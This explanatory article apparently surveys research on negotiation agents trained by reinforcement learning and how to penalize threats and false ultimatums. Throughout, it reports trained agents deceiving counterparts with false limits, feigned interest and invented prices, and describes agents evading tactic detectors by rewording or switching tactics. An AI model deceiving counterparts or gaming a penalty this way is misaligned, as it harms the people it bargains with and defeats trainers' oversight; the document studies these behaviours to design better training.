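# Penalizing threats and ultimatums in negotiation agents trained by reinforcement learning

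## Threats, ultimatums and how negotiation agents are trained

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or a company. It makes offers, replies to its counterpart's offers and decides when to accept. Recent agents mostly run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so they argue in ordinary sentences as well as in numbers. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiates many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior came before a good deal. That behavior may include misleading the counterpart, threatening it, or declaring a final offer that isn't final. A trainer who wants good deals without these tactics can subtract some reward, called a penalty, each time the agent uses one. The penalty's effect on the agent depends on what the agent gained from the pressure, as a single sale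 can show.

### One sale and its surplus

Suppose a buyer can pay up to 100 for a used bicycle, and the seller needs at least 60 to cover costs. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The gap between them, 40, is the surplus, and any price from 60 to 100 divides it. At 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15. If they fail to agree, both gain nothing, so each would prefer a poor price inside the range to no deal. If the buyer's limit were 50, no price would suit both, and walking away would be the right result.

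Usually neither party knows the other's reservation price, which gives both a reason to misstate their own. But the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that knowing each other's reservation prices would not settle the price either. Whatever price they name, at least one of them would have accepted something worse, and the other knows it. Eventually one party concedes because they expect that the other won't. A buyer who wants the bicycle for 65 therefore has to make the seller expect that the buyer won't concede, and pressure is one way to do that.

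Negotiators can enlarge the surplus by trading concessions, while threats and ultimatums mostly affect who gets it. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, for example, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had agents bargain over contracts with seven to ten terms, where each side could give way on terms it cared little about and ask for something in return.

### Threats and their neighbors

Several kinds of statement sound alike in a negotiation and differ in what the speaker is doing. The buyer of the bicycle might use any of these:

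| Statement | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Take 70, or I'll file a complaint against your shop." | The buyer will make the seller worse off unless the seller complies |
| Warning | "The marketplace raises its fees tomorrow, so waiting will cost you." | The buyer reports a harm that the buyer neither causes nor controls |
| Promise | "Take 70, and I'll buy my next two bicycles here." | The buyer will confer a benefit if the seller complies |
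| Honest limit | "I can't pay more than 100." | The buyer states the true reservation price |
| Ultimatum | "100 is my final offer. Refuse it and I'm leaving." | The buyer presents an offer as final and says that refusal ends the talks |
| False ultimatum | "70 is my final offer. Refuse it and I'm leaving." | The same, from a buyer who would go on to pay 80 |

The true and the false ultimatum differ by one number, and only someone who knows the buyer's limit and what the buyer would do next can tell them apart. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller facing a best bid of $10.45 replied that it could not accept less than the list price of $34.99. In its private reasoning, the seller wrote that the purpose was to push for profit. Whether the reply was false depends on the seller's cost, which a reader can't determine from the wording.

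Warnings are harder to separate from threats than the table suggests, because writers use the word "warning" in two ways. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson says that a warning reports a danger that exists independently of the speaker, while a threat creates a new one. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, also counts some statements about what the speaker will do as warnings. In his usage, a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is warning him, because he would want to call them anyway, but if he says he will shoot, he is threatening him. This distinction helps predict which statements people will believe, but it is less useful for deciding what to penalize because it depends on incentives that may not appear in the conversation. The table's wider definition covers both of the landowner's statements.

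A bluff still counts as a threat under that definition. Anderson argues that a credible threat can wrong its target even when the speaker doesn't intend to carry it out, and that lying about someone else's plans is a different kind of wrong. So a trainer can penalize threats without finding out whether the agent meant them, but has to find that out to penalize false ultimatums.

Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent goes along. In practice, the two are combined. A buyer who says "take 70, or I'll file a complaint" is also promising not to file one if the seller takes 70. Without that promise, the seller would have no reason to give in.

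### Worse off than what?

A threat leaves someone "worse off" compared with some other situation. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick made the choice of that situation, which he called the baseline, central to the analysis of threats. He described it as the normal or expected course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a robber and a travel salesman. The robber is making a threat because he will hurt a passerby for keeping her wallet, when she would normally keep it and come to no harm. The salesman who withholds a vacation from a customer who doesn't pay is only making an offer, since people don't normally get vacations for free.

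By this test, walking away from the bicycle is not a threat, because the seller still has an unsold bicycle, as before the buyer came in. Filing a complaint is different because it leaves the seller worse off than before. An ultimatum can therefore put a lot of pressure on someone without threatening them in Nozick's sense, which is a good reason to distinguish the two. The labeling instructions in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) don't make this distinction, since both allow talk of failed negotiations to count as threatening when the speaker uses it as leverage.

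Nozick's own hard case is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and Kiener's *Coercion* records the complaint that this gives too much weight to subjective preference. The complaint has force, because if preference settled every case, as one later writer proposed, a power company that cut off customers for not paying would be coercing them, since they would prefer free electricity. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer asks instead whether the speaker proposes to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which often depends on rights.

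The same problem arises in commerce when a supplier that has delivered every month says it will stop unless the price goes up. This is a threat if a contract still entitles the customer to the deliveries, but an ultimatum if the contract has run out, because the supplier then owes nothing more. A workable baseline for a trainer is therefore whatever the counterpart would have had if the talks had never begun, including anything owed under existing contracts. This baseline would not satisfy Nozick's critics, since in the slave case the starting position is itself unjust, but it works for most buying and selling.

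Nozick also held that coercion has to succeed, and that if the target refuses, there was only an attempt. Kiener notes that other theorists reject this and treat coercion as a technique that may or may not work. Their view suits training better, because a penalty that applied only when the counterpart gave in would leave the agent free to keep trying.

### When a final offer is believed

Most threats have the obvious weakness that the speaker would prefer not to carry them out when the time comes, which Schelling considers the mark of a real threat. Once the seller has refused, filing a complaint would take the buyer an afternoon and would not produce a bicycle. A seller who sees this can ignore the threat.

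A threat is credible when the speaker would have a reason to carry it out after a refusal, or would no longer have a choice. People make their threats credible by staking their reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to a representative whose instructions cannot change. The threat doesn't have to hurt the target more than the speaker. In Schelling's example, a driver with a new car threatens to smash it into someone's old one, which may work if the other driver believes the threat. Anderson's conditions for credibility include some about the target, who must be unable to easily avoid the harm and must have reason to think that complying will prevent it.

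The same reasoning explains the power of a final offer. Schelling imagines a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes a binding, public bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even one dollar more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 really is his limit. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and takes the money unless, as Schelling allows, the seller is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

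If a bicycle buyer could bind itself to a price of 61 in this way, the seller would gain 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If the seller accepted, the buyer would keep 39 of the 40. Schelling describes this as turning an open-ended negotiation into a game with two moves, in which one side fixes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it.

A buyer who makes a false ultimatum is trying to get this result without being bound. If the seller believes it, it works as well as a real commitment, and the buyer gives up nothing to make it. If the seller doesn't, the buyer must either lose a deal that both wanted or back down, and Schelling observes that backing down can expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the next one harder to believe. Real commitments can fail in a worse way. If the buyer is bound to 70 and the seller is bound at the same moment to 90, no sale takes place and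 the whole 40 is lost.

### Training on the value of deals

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next move based on what has happened so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. An episode is one complete negotiation, from the opening message to a deal or a breakdown. When it ends, a formula converts the outcome into a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward episodes more likely.

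Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer in this way on 802 real products. With a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the buyer's reward for a deal was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

which, when a profitable deal exists, is the share of the surplus that the buyer kept. Buying the bicycle at 70 would score 30/40, or 0.75, and buying it at 100 would score 0. Ending without a deal also scored 0, and offering more than the budget ended the episode at −1. If the seller's cost was above the budget, any deal at all would have scored −1, so the buyer did best to leave.

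The formula has no term for how the buyer got its price. A reward-only agent is one trained this way, on the value of its deals with no penalty on tactics. Both Liu and colleagues and Tabacof and Joglekar used algorithms that play out a group of episodes and compare each one's reward with the others'. Training then makes the agent's messages in the higher-reward episodes more probable and those in the lower-reward episodes less probable. Because the comparison covers the agent's whole side of a dialogue, an ultimatum in a successful negotiation becomes more probable along with the greeting and the arithmetic, whether or not it helped. Over thousands of episodes, phrases that do help appear more often in the higher-reward episodes, so the agent can learn to make threats that work without anyone asking for them.

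Which tactics help a negotiation agent depends on its counterpart. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against a fixed seller, which the software prevented from selling below cost. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. A frozen counterpart never learns, so a bluff that fools it once can keep fooling it. In self-play, the agent instead bargains against a copy of itself that is also learning. A bluff should become less useful as the copy learns to call it, but two copies that both learn to hold out may also stop reaching deals. Tabacof and Joglekar found that the lessons learned from fixed counterparts can be narrow. They tested their sellers on two unfamiliar buyers, one of them a later GPT model related to the training buyers. One version of their smallest seller improved mainly against the GPT model, scoring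 0.175 higher against it than against the other buyer. The gap for other versions of the same seller was between 0.032 and 0.079.

The reward also determines which ultimatums an agent has reason to carry out. Tabacof and Joglekar scored a deal between 0 and 1 and a failed negotiation at −0.3, so even the worst possible contract scored higher than no contract. Their seller therefore always did better by backing down from a final offer than by letting the talks collapse. It also could not walk out, because its only actions were to make a counteroffer or accept, and a negotiation failed only by running past twelve rounds. Liu and colleagues' buyer could quit, and lost nothing by doing so when the only price on offer was its full budget. In both designs, an agent's exposed bluff did not carry over into later negotiations, as a human trader's might.

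If each use of the named tactic carries a penalty of p, an agent that would otherwise earn a reward of R and uses the tactic n times receives R − pn. With p at 0.2, a buyer who used one detected threat to get the bicycle for 70 would score 0.55 instead of 0.75. Trainers already subtract from the reward for other reasons. Tabacof and Joglekar, for example, subtracted up to 0.05 for messages that the software could not parse and up to 0.05 for negotiations that ran beyond nine rounds.

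A program can count rounds and parsing errors exactly, but recognizing a threat usually requires a judge model, which is a language model that reads the dialogue and labels or scores the tactics in it. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided scoring individual turns because, they argue, it would require a judge or a rule about concessions and would build the trainer's own ideas about strategy into the agent. Someone who penalizes threats wants to build in some of those ideas. But the objection still applies if the judge mistakes firm bargaining for a threat, because the agent will then learn to be less firm.

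### What a penalty can do

Suppose a reward-only buyer gets the bicycle for 70 on average while making frequent false ultimatums, and its trainer starts to penalize them. The trainer hopes the buyer will stop announcing final offers it doesn't mean, without switching to similar pressure, and will bargain over the worn tires and the price of comparable bicycles.

The buyer may instead stop saying "final offer" and falsely claim that another seller is asking 68. This is substitution, a move from a penalized tactic to an unpenalized one that puts similar pressure on the counterpart. The count of ultimatums falls to zero, but the seller is no better off.

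The penalty may also make the agent a worse bargainer. A buyer agent penalized for firm language may stop refusing bad offers, or stop stating its true limit, and pay 95 to a seller who would have accepted 75.

These results can occur together. An agent might give up half of its ultimatums, replace some of the others with invented rivals, and pay more. The average price alone can't distinguish these results. If it rises from 70 to 75, the buyer may have lost some skill, or only the gains from its bluffs. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, also matters. A buyer that pays 70 but closes only 80% of its negotiations gains an average of 24 per attempt, the same as one that pays 75 and closes 96%, but sellers do better with the second buyer.

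Few studies test any of this directly on threats and ultimatums. The closest work either labels threatening messages in negotiations (*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*; *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*) or trains bargainers on rewards with no term for threats (Liu et al.; Tabacof and Joglekar). Most of the evidence on penalties comes from studies of deception by language models and broken agreements in the board game Diplomacy. A false ultimatum is partly a deception, so findings about lying may apply to it fairly well. They apply less well to threats, because an agent can make a threat it intends to carry out without saying anything untrue.

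## Finding out which pressure tactics training produces

Before penalizing threats or ultimatums, a trainer needs to know how often an agent trained without the penalty uses them. If the agent almost never does, the penalty will almost never apply, and the trainer will learn little from a low count afterward.

The trainer also needs to know where the agent's habits came from. A language model can bluff before anyone trains it to negotiate. Developers often then train it to copy example negotiations before reinforcement learning starts, and this imitation training adds more habits. If the finished agent bluffs more than the original model did, the cause may be the examples rather than the reward.

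Five studies of reward-only agents all found that the agents learned to hold out for better terms in some form. The evidence on final offers and false claims is patchier, and none of the studies counted threats.

### Holding out

The earliest of these experiments used neural networks far smaller than today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two negotiators divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each negotiator, but they valued the individual items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing this game and trained an agent to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

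They then tried two ways to make the agent bargain better. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practiced against a fixed copy of the imitation agent and learned from its scores. Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, although only one of the two agents was learning. When they let both learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. In the other method, called rollouts, the agent planned ahead. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the message with the best average score.

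The agent with both improvements negotiated harder. Its conversations with people lasted an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and it tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked well with the simulated partner: the agent scored 8.3 points out of 10 and reached agreement 94.4% of the time. People were less patient and agreed with it in only 57.2% of dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent, even though walking away earned them nothing.

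When people did agree, the tougher agent scored 8.0 points and the imitation agent 6.2. Counting failed negotiations as zeros, the tougher agent averaged 4.6 and the imitation agent 4.7, while the people's average fell from 5.8 with the imitation agent to 4.2 with the tougher one. Holding out therefore left the people much worse off and gained the agent nothing. A trainer who tested the agent only on the simulated partner would never have discovered this.

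Some of this pressure came from planning rather than training. The share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement fell to 67.3% with reinforcement learning alone and to 72.1% with planning by rollouts alone. A penalty during training would not directly change how an agent plans when it writes a message, so a trainer should measure the effects of training and planning separately.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar standoff nine years later, but their buyer got past it. They trained it for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, against a fixed seller that ran on the same language model. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds. They divide the training into four phases:

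- **Iterations 0 to 12:** The buyer started out making first offers close to its full budget. It quickly learned to open much lower.
- **Iterations 12 to 20:** It opened so low that sellers kept walking away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point of the run. The average reward stalled, because a few excellent deals were offset by many failures.
- **Iterations 20 to 30:** It raised its first offers slightly and the deal rate recovered.
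- **Iterations 30 to 60:** It lowered its first offers again, but this time the deal rate stayed at around 90%.

With training, the buyer's average reward on products it hadn't seen before rose from 0.01 to 0.77, its deal rate from 73% to 92%, and its share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%. The buyer also learned to leave when the seller's cost was above its budget. This matters for ultimatums because a counterpart has to consider that an agent with this training might walk out.

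Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. They infer this from the numbers and from reading dialogues, but they did not count which tactics the buyer used at each stage. The buyer may also have learned how the seller used in training tends to concede. Against an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4, its reward was only 0.41 and its deal rate 75%, though GPT-5.4 may be a tougher seller than the one used in training. The reward was still well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller, so the trained buyer had learned something more general too.

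The phases also complicate before-and-after comparisons. A reward-only agent is in a deadlock at iteration 15 and gets out of it by iteration 60. If someone stops training a penalized agent early and compares it with a fully trained reward-only agent, some of the difference will come from the amount of training.

### Low openings and slow concessions

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, give the most detailed account of how an agent's bargaining changes. Working at Microsoft, they trained a small language model on six tasks, including the 2017 task of dividing books, hats and balls. Their method, SocialRL, rewards only the final outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

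In one task, a buyer with a private target price haggles over an item listed on the classified ads site Craigslist. The untrained buyer's first offer was below its target in 3% of negotiations. Imitation training raised this to 71%, and reinforcement learning to 78%. After reinforcement learning, the buyer also conceded more slowly, and its third offer was still below target on average.

In one pair of negotiations, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, refused a price of $250 and paid $190.

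A second buying task, called Marketplace, produced the same pattern. The untrained buyer's first offer averaged 96% of its reservation price, which left it almost no room to bargain. It also told the seller its reservation price or budget in 62% of its opening messages. After reinforcement learning, the average first offer was 36% of the reservation price, and the disclosures had practically stopped.

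The same training run that teaches an agent to bluff also teaches it to make low offers and, as a buyer, to keep its budget private. A low offer is neither a threat nor an ultimatum, and withholding a budget isn't lying. Most people would want an agent to learn both tactics, but whoever labels the dialogues may see them as pressure.

### Final offers and firm language

Hua and colleagues also counted how many messages were polite and how many contained firm language, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable", in four tasks: Craigslist, Deal or No Deal, Job Interview and CaSiNo. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter agree on five terms, including salary and workplace. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.

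| Task | Measure | Untrained | After imitation training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Interview | Firm | 2% | 7% | 43% |
| | Polite | 35% | 12% | 40% |
| Craigslist | Firm | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| | Polite | 53% | 15% | 51% |
| CaSiNo | Firm | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| | Polite | 16% | 10% | 59% |
| Deal or No Deal | Firm | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| | Polite | 8% | 15% | 36% |

The largest increase was in Job Interview, where 43% of messages were firm after training. Negotiations averaged 3.8 turns with one message per turn, so this is about 1.6 firm messages per negotiation, up from fewer than one per ten negotiations before training.

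In Deal or No Deal, the agent trained by reinforcement learning had skipped imitation training. It started from the untrained model, with firm language at 2%, and stayed there, so the figures don't show that reinforcement learning cut firm language from 23% to 2%. The Craigslist and Job Interview agents had imitation training first, so the tasks differ in how the agents were prepared as well as in their rules. It isn't clear which difference explains the gap between 2% and 43%. Imitation training can't be the full explanation, because the CaSiNo agent also skipped it and its firm language still rose to 11%.

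The agents stayed polite while using firm language. Compared with the untrained model, they were much more polite in CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, slightly more polite in Job Interview and about as polite in Craigslist. Hua and colleagues call this polite commitment. Searching only for hostile messages will therefore miss most of the pressure.

### What a count of firm phrases mixes together

A trainer can't tell from these percentages how many false ultimatums the agents made. The bicycle buyer's true final offer of 100 and false final offer of 70 would each count as one firm message. If a trainer penalized both, the agent would learn to stop stating its real limit as well as false ones.

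The problem is worse when the parties negotiate over several terms. In Job Interview, a worker's true limit concerns the value of the whole package, so a worker who calls the workplace "non-negotiable" might well give it up for enough salary. One trained agent in CaSiNo insisted, "I require at least 2 food packages," although the scoring rules set no such minimum. The claim was probably false, but it was not an ultimatum because the agent did not say that the talks would otherwise end.

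The measured rate also depends on how researchers count. Besides the 23% in the table, Hua and colleagues report 13.3% for phrases like "final offer" and "firm limit" in the Craigslist buyer's messages. The two figures presumably come from counting different phrases or different sets of messages. A trainer who compares agents before and after a penalty has to use the same list of phrases for both.

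A dialogue from Liu and colleagues shows what the count leaves out. A buyer with a $56 budget was negotiating for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and truthfully said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer paid its whole budget and gained nothing.

After training, the buyer opened at $10 and then offered $25. The seller asked for $35. In its private reasoning, the buyer noted that $35 was within its budget but decided that $30 would put strong pressure on the seller. It then wrote, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller reasoned that the buyer had capped its offer, and accepted. The buyer kept about 79% of the surplus.

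The buyer's claim was false, since it could have paid another $26, and its reasoning suggests it would have paid at least some of that. But it never said it would leave if the seller refused. Under a strict definition, the claim is a false statement of a limit and not a false ultimatum, although the seller treated it as final. A trainer has to decide in advance whether to count such cases, because if they aren't counted, an agent could learn to drop the words "or I'm leaving" and keep most of the effect. This is only one dialogue, and Liu and colleagues don't say how often the buyer made such claims.

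The seller, which had not been trained to negotiate, was bluffing too. Earlier in the same conversation, it had said it couldn't go below $30, which was nearly $7 above its cost.

In a simulation, a trainer can identify false ultimatums from the agent's reservation price and its next move. Liu and colleagues record each formal offer separately from its accompanying message, as does *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). If an agent calls 70 its final offer and then bids 75, the record shows that the ultimatum was false. If the seller accepts 70, there is no next move to check, but the trainer can restart the conversation from the same message, have the seller refuse, and see what the agent does. A few hundred of these replays would give a far better estimate of how often the agent makes false ultimatums than searching its messages for a list of phrases.

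### False claims

Some agents pressured their counterparts with claims unrelated to a final offer. Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent feigned interest in an item so that it could concede it later. In one dialogue, two hats were worth five points each to the agent, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and the books. When the person objected, it settled for the hats and let the person have the rest. The agent scored 10 points, its maximum, and the person scored 6.

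Lewis and colleagues call this deception and explain why training could produce it. The people in their data were mostly honest, so an agent that imitates them will rarely write a deceptive message, but an agent that chooses messages by their expected score will write one whenever doing so raises that score. This dialogue doesn't establish the explanation, plausible as it is, because an agent that just asks for nearly everything at the start would have written the same opening. The researchers also don't report how many cases there were, so the tactic is hard to use as a baseline.

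Hua and colleagues measured how often their Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices or comparable items. It did so in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after imitation training. These claims are suspicious because the task gave the buyer no outside information about comparable prices, and the researchers acknowledge that it invented some of them.

Here the jump came from imitation training, before reinforcement learning began. A trainer who looked only at the finished agent might blame the reward and try to fix it, when changing the imitation examples would be simpler. If training later penalizes final offers, an agent with this habit already has another way to push the price down and may switch to it.

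In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested more directly whether training for profit makes agents less honest. Their buyers and sellers bargained over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The two reservation prices always left room for a deal, and in some conditions only one party knew both.

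A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated the honesty of each dialogue from 0 to 4, using both sides' reservation prices. A 0 meant the negotiator lied outright about its own limit, and a 2 meant it kept quiet about the limit without misleading anyone. Five models with no extra training already tended to mislead when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3.

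However, misleading the other party didn't secure the larger share. When the seller had the extra information, the buyer kept 58% to 70% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the less informed party benefited from starting with an ambitious price. So even an accurate count of misleading messages doesn't measure how much pressure those messages put on the other party.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own share of the surplus. They trained it either as a buyer or as a seller, using two different algorithms, and left the counterpart untrained. These are the results for the condition in which each agent trained:

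| Trained role | Algorithm | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

All four agents got better prices and became less honest. The CISPO seller pushed so hard that its average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers who made a deal lost money on average. Its deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points. As a result, its profit per negotiation rose by only 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for the more moderate GRPO seller.

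One reason to be careful with the honesty scores is that the untrained seller's score also fell, by about 0.1, while the buyer was training with CISPO. Either the seller behaved differently with a tougher buyer, or the judge model's rating of one party affected its rating of the other. The seller's scores changed less consistently with GRPO, so the GRPO results are better evidence that training made the buyer less honest.

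The amount of dishonesty also depended on how the rewards were processed. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced the rewards in each group of negotiations with their ranks before updating the model. When they used the raw rewards instead, the CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, while its price advantage shrank only from 0.46 to 0.40. The buyer was pursuing the same profit in both cases. A trainer therefore has to train a reward-only agent with exactly the settings that the penalized agent will use, rather than rely on a baseline from someone else's experiment.

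The scores also don't separate ultimatums from other statements, because they are based on everything a party says about its own limit. A false final offer and a vague complaint about costs both lower the score, but a sincere threat might not.

### Pressure that the words don't reveal

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices mostly shifted toward the seller instead of settling in the middle, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

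Only failed deals reduce total welfare in this setup, because the price just divides the surplus. In one condition, welfare fell from 0.90 of the available surplus to 0.83. The researchers' summary lists a welfare loss of up to 0.14 from self-play, but in their detailed results that figure comes from tests in which the trained model played only the seller. The largest welfare loss they describe for self-play is about 0.08.

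The messages showed little of this. In one scenario, a seller needed at least $4.52 for a bag of salt and the buyer could pay up to $6.17. The untrained seller offered a fair price and asked for $5.50, and the two traded at $5.84. After self-play training, the seller wrote, "I'm looking for a fair price that benefits both parties," and asked for $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

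The seller's opening message contained no threats, final offers, or specific claims about the seller's costs. The judge model still gave the seller 0 for honesty, the score for an outright lie about its limit. Part of the measured decline in honesty may therefore reflect the prices agents asked for rather than what they wrote.

The buyer was also at fault in the salt deal, because it accepted a price above its own limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rules allowed this. Liu and colleagues' rule against exceeding the budget almost entirely stopped their buyer from doing so within a few iterations. Rules like this can prevent some of the harm from pressure without penalizing the party that applies it.

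Agents can also apply pressure without words. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that exchanged only numerical offers. In one experiment, one agent proposed how to divide three issues and another decided whether to accept, while the value of a deal shrank by 5% each round. At first the second agent accepted every offer. About 1,600 rounds into training, it began to let negotiations fail, and both agents' rewards dropped sharply. The first agent then started making fairer offers.

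Chang calls this a non-credible threat, because a perfectly rational agent would not refuse a deal that leaves it better off. That label is debatable, because the second agent repeatedly refused such deals and the first agent learned to expect it, which makes the threat rather credible in Schelling's sense. The refusals also left the first agent no worse off than before the talks, so they resemble an ultimatum more than a threat.

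The refusals led to a more even split. This was one experiment with one set of preferences, but it is a counterexample to the idea that trainers should discourage every kind of pressure, since an agent that can never refuse has no defense against a greedy counterpart.

Something similar probably happened in Hua and colleagues' Deal or No Deal task, where the agent used firm language in only 2% of its messages. Across the tasks, the untrained models rejected offers outright in 0% to 3% of their actions. After reinforcement learning, the Deal or No Deal agent did so in about 14%, and its average score rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The agent had become a firmer negotiator while rarely using firm language, so a trainer who relied on the phrase count would have missed the change.

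### Common tactics and missing threats

Holding out is the most dependable result of training an agent on the value of its deals. It appeared with old and new models, in one-issue and multi-issue negotiations, and with and without language. Ambitious prices are nearly as common in the price negotiations. A trainer can expect both from almost any agent trained only on reward.

All four studies that used language found false claims, but the origin and extent of those claims vary. Untrained models already make some, imitation training can add more, and the effect of reinforcement learning depends on settings as minor as how the trainer ranks the rewards. Firm language varies most, and can appear in nearly half of an agent's messages in one task and almost none in another. Nobody has yet measured how much of it consists of false ultimatums.

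None of the five studies describes an agent that learned to threaten its counterpart with anything worse than no deal. This is weak evidence that training doesn't produce such threats, because the researchers weren't looking for them. Hua and colleagues counted firm phrases and Miceli-Barone and colleagues rated honesty, and either measure could have missed an explicit threat.

The agents also had little to threaten with. They couldn't file a complaint, leave a bad review or cancel a later order, and most never dealt with the same counterpart twice. An agent might still have tried an empty threat, since the other side was often a language model that could have believed it. But a simulation in which the worst possible outcome is a failed sale is a poor test of whether agents learn to make threats.

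Liu and colleagues provide a hint that threats could benefit a seller. To test how well their buyer coped with hostility, they instructed a seller to use insults, threats and harsh language. The buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 with the ordinary seller to 0.50, and its deal rate fell from 92% to 73%. The instructions combined threats with general rudeness, so the test doesn't show which hurt the buyer, and the seller lost some deals too. Still, if hostile messages can affect a trained buyer's results this much, a seller trained on profit might learn to use them without being told to.

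Threats may be rare, which would make a penalty on them hard to test. Suppose a reward-only agent makes a threat in one of every thousand negotiations. With 512 negotiations per iteration, as in Liu and colleagues' training, the penalty would apply about once every two iterations, which gives the agent very little to learn from. A final test of 512 negotiations would contain no threats more than half the time, even if the penalty had done nothing. The trainer would need either many thousands of test negotiations or a simulation in which agents have something to threaten each other with. Final offers are a much easier place to start, at least in tasks like Job Interview, where the reward-only agent uses firm language in almost every negotiation.

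## Defining and detecting the tactic to be penalized

A penalty only discourages what a detector reports. If the detector reports the words "final offer", the agent learns to avoid those words, whether or not it stops making final offers. A trainer therefore needs a written definition of threats and false ultimatums, and a detector that applies it with few mistakes.

### What to label

The simplest detector is a list of phrases such as "final offer" and "take it or leave it", much like Hua and colleagues' counts of firm language. Anyone can read the list and see why it flagged a message. But it also flags a seller who writes "this isn't a take it or leave it offer", and it misses one who writes "I won't be making another offer after this." An agent tries thousands of wordings during reinforcement learning, so if it gains from ultimatums, it will probably find some that aren't on the list.

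A judge model can label whole messages by their meaning instead. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had models label players' messages for eight tactics, including apologies, compliments and reasoning, though not threats. Labeling each message shows where the agent used a tactic, but it misses pressure that builds over several messages. Two messages can put pressure on a seller even if neither is a threat by itself, as when a buyer mentions that it reviews every shop it deals with and three messages later says it hopes to have something nice to write.

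The judge model in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* could catch a case like this because it received the transcript of a whole game before labeling each round. However, a round contained up to ten messages, so the label shows which agent made a threat but not which message contained it.

Software can also look for pressure in the offers alone. A bicycle buyer who bids 70 four times in a row is holding out, however friendly its messages are. This method would catch the trained agents that sent bland messages with extreme prices. But a buyer whose limit really is 70 would make the same four bids. The method could also miss an ultimatum that works at once, because there would be only one offer and an acceptance to examine.

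Finally, a trainer can label acts, such as filing a complaint or quitting the talks. Software can log these without error. But an agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so a count of acts includes only the threats that failed. An agent whose threats always succeeded would have a count of zero.

The message is probably the best unit to judge for most purposes, with the judge reading the conversation up to that point. The offers and acts are useful for checking what the agent said against what it did.

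### A rule for threats

*Talk is Cheap* gives a complete rule for labeling language as threatening. Three conditions must all hold: the agent states or implies bad consequences if its partner doesn't comply; the language is coercive, punitive or like an ultimatum; and the pressure is meant to change what the partner does. The rule excludes firm statements of preference, refusals with no consequence attached, and neutral explanations of how the game works.

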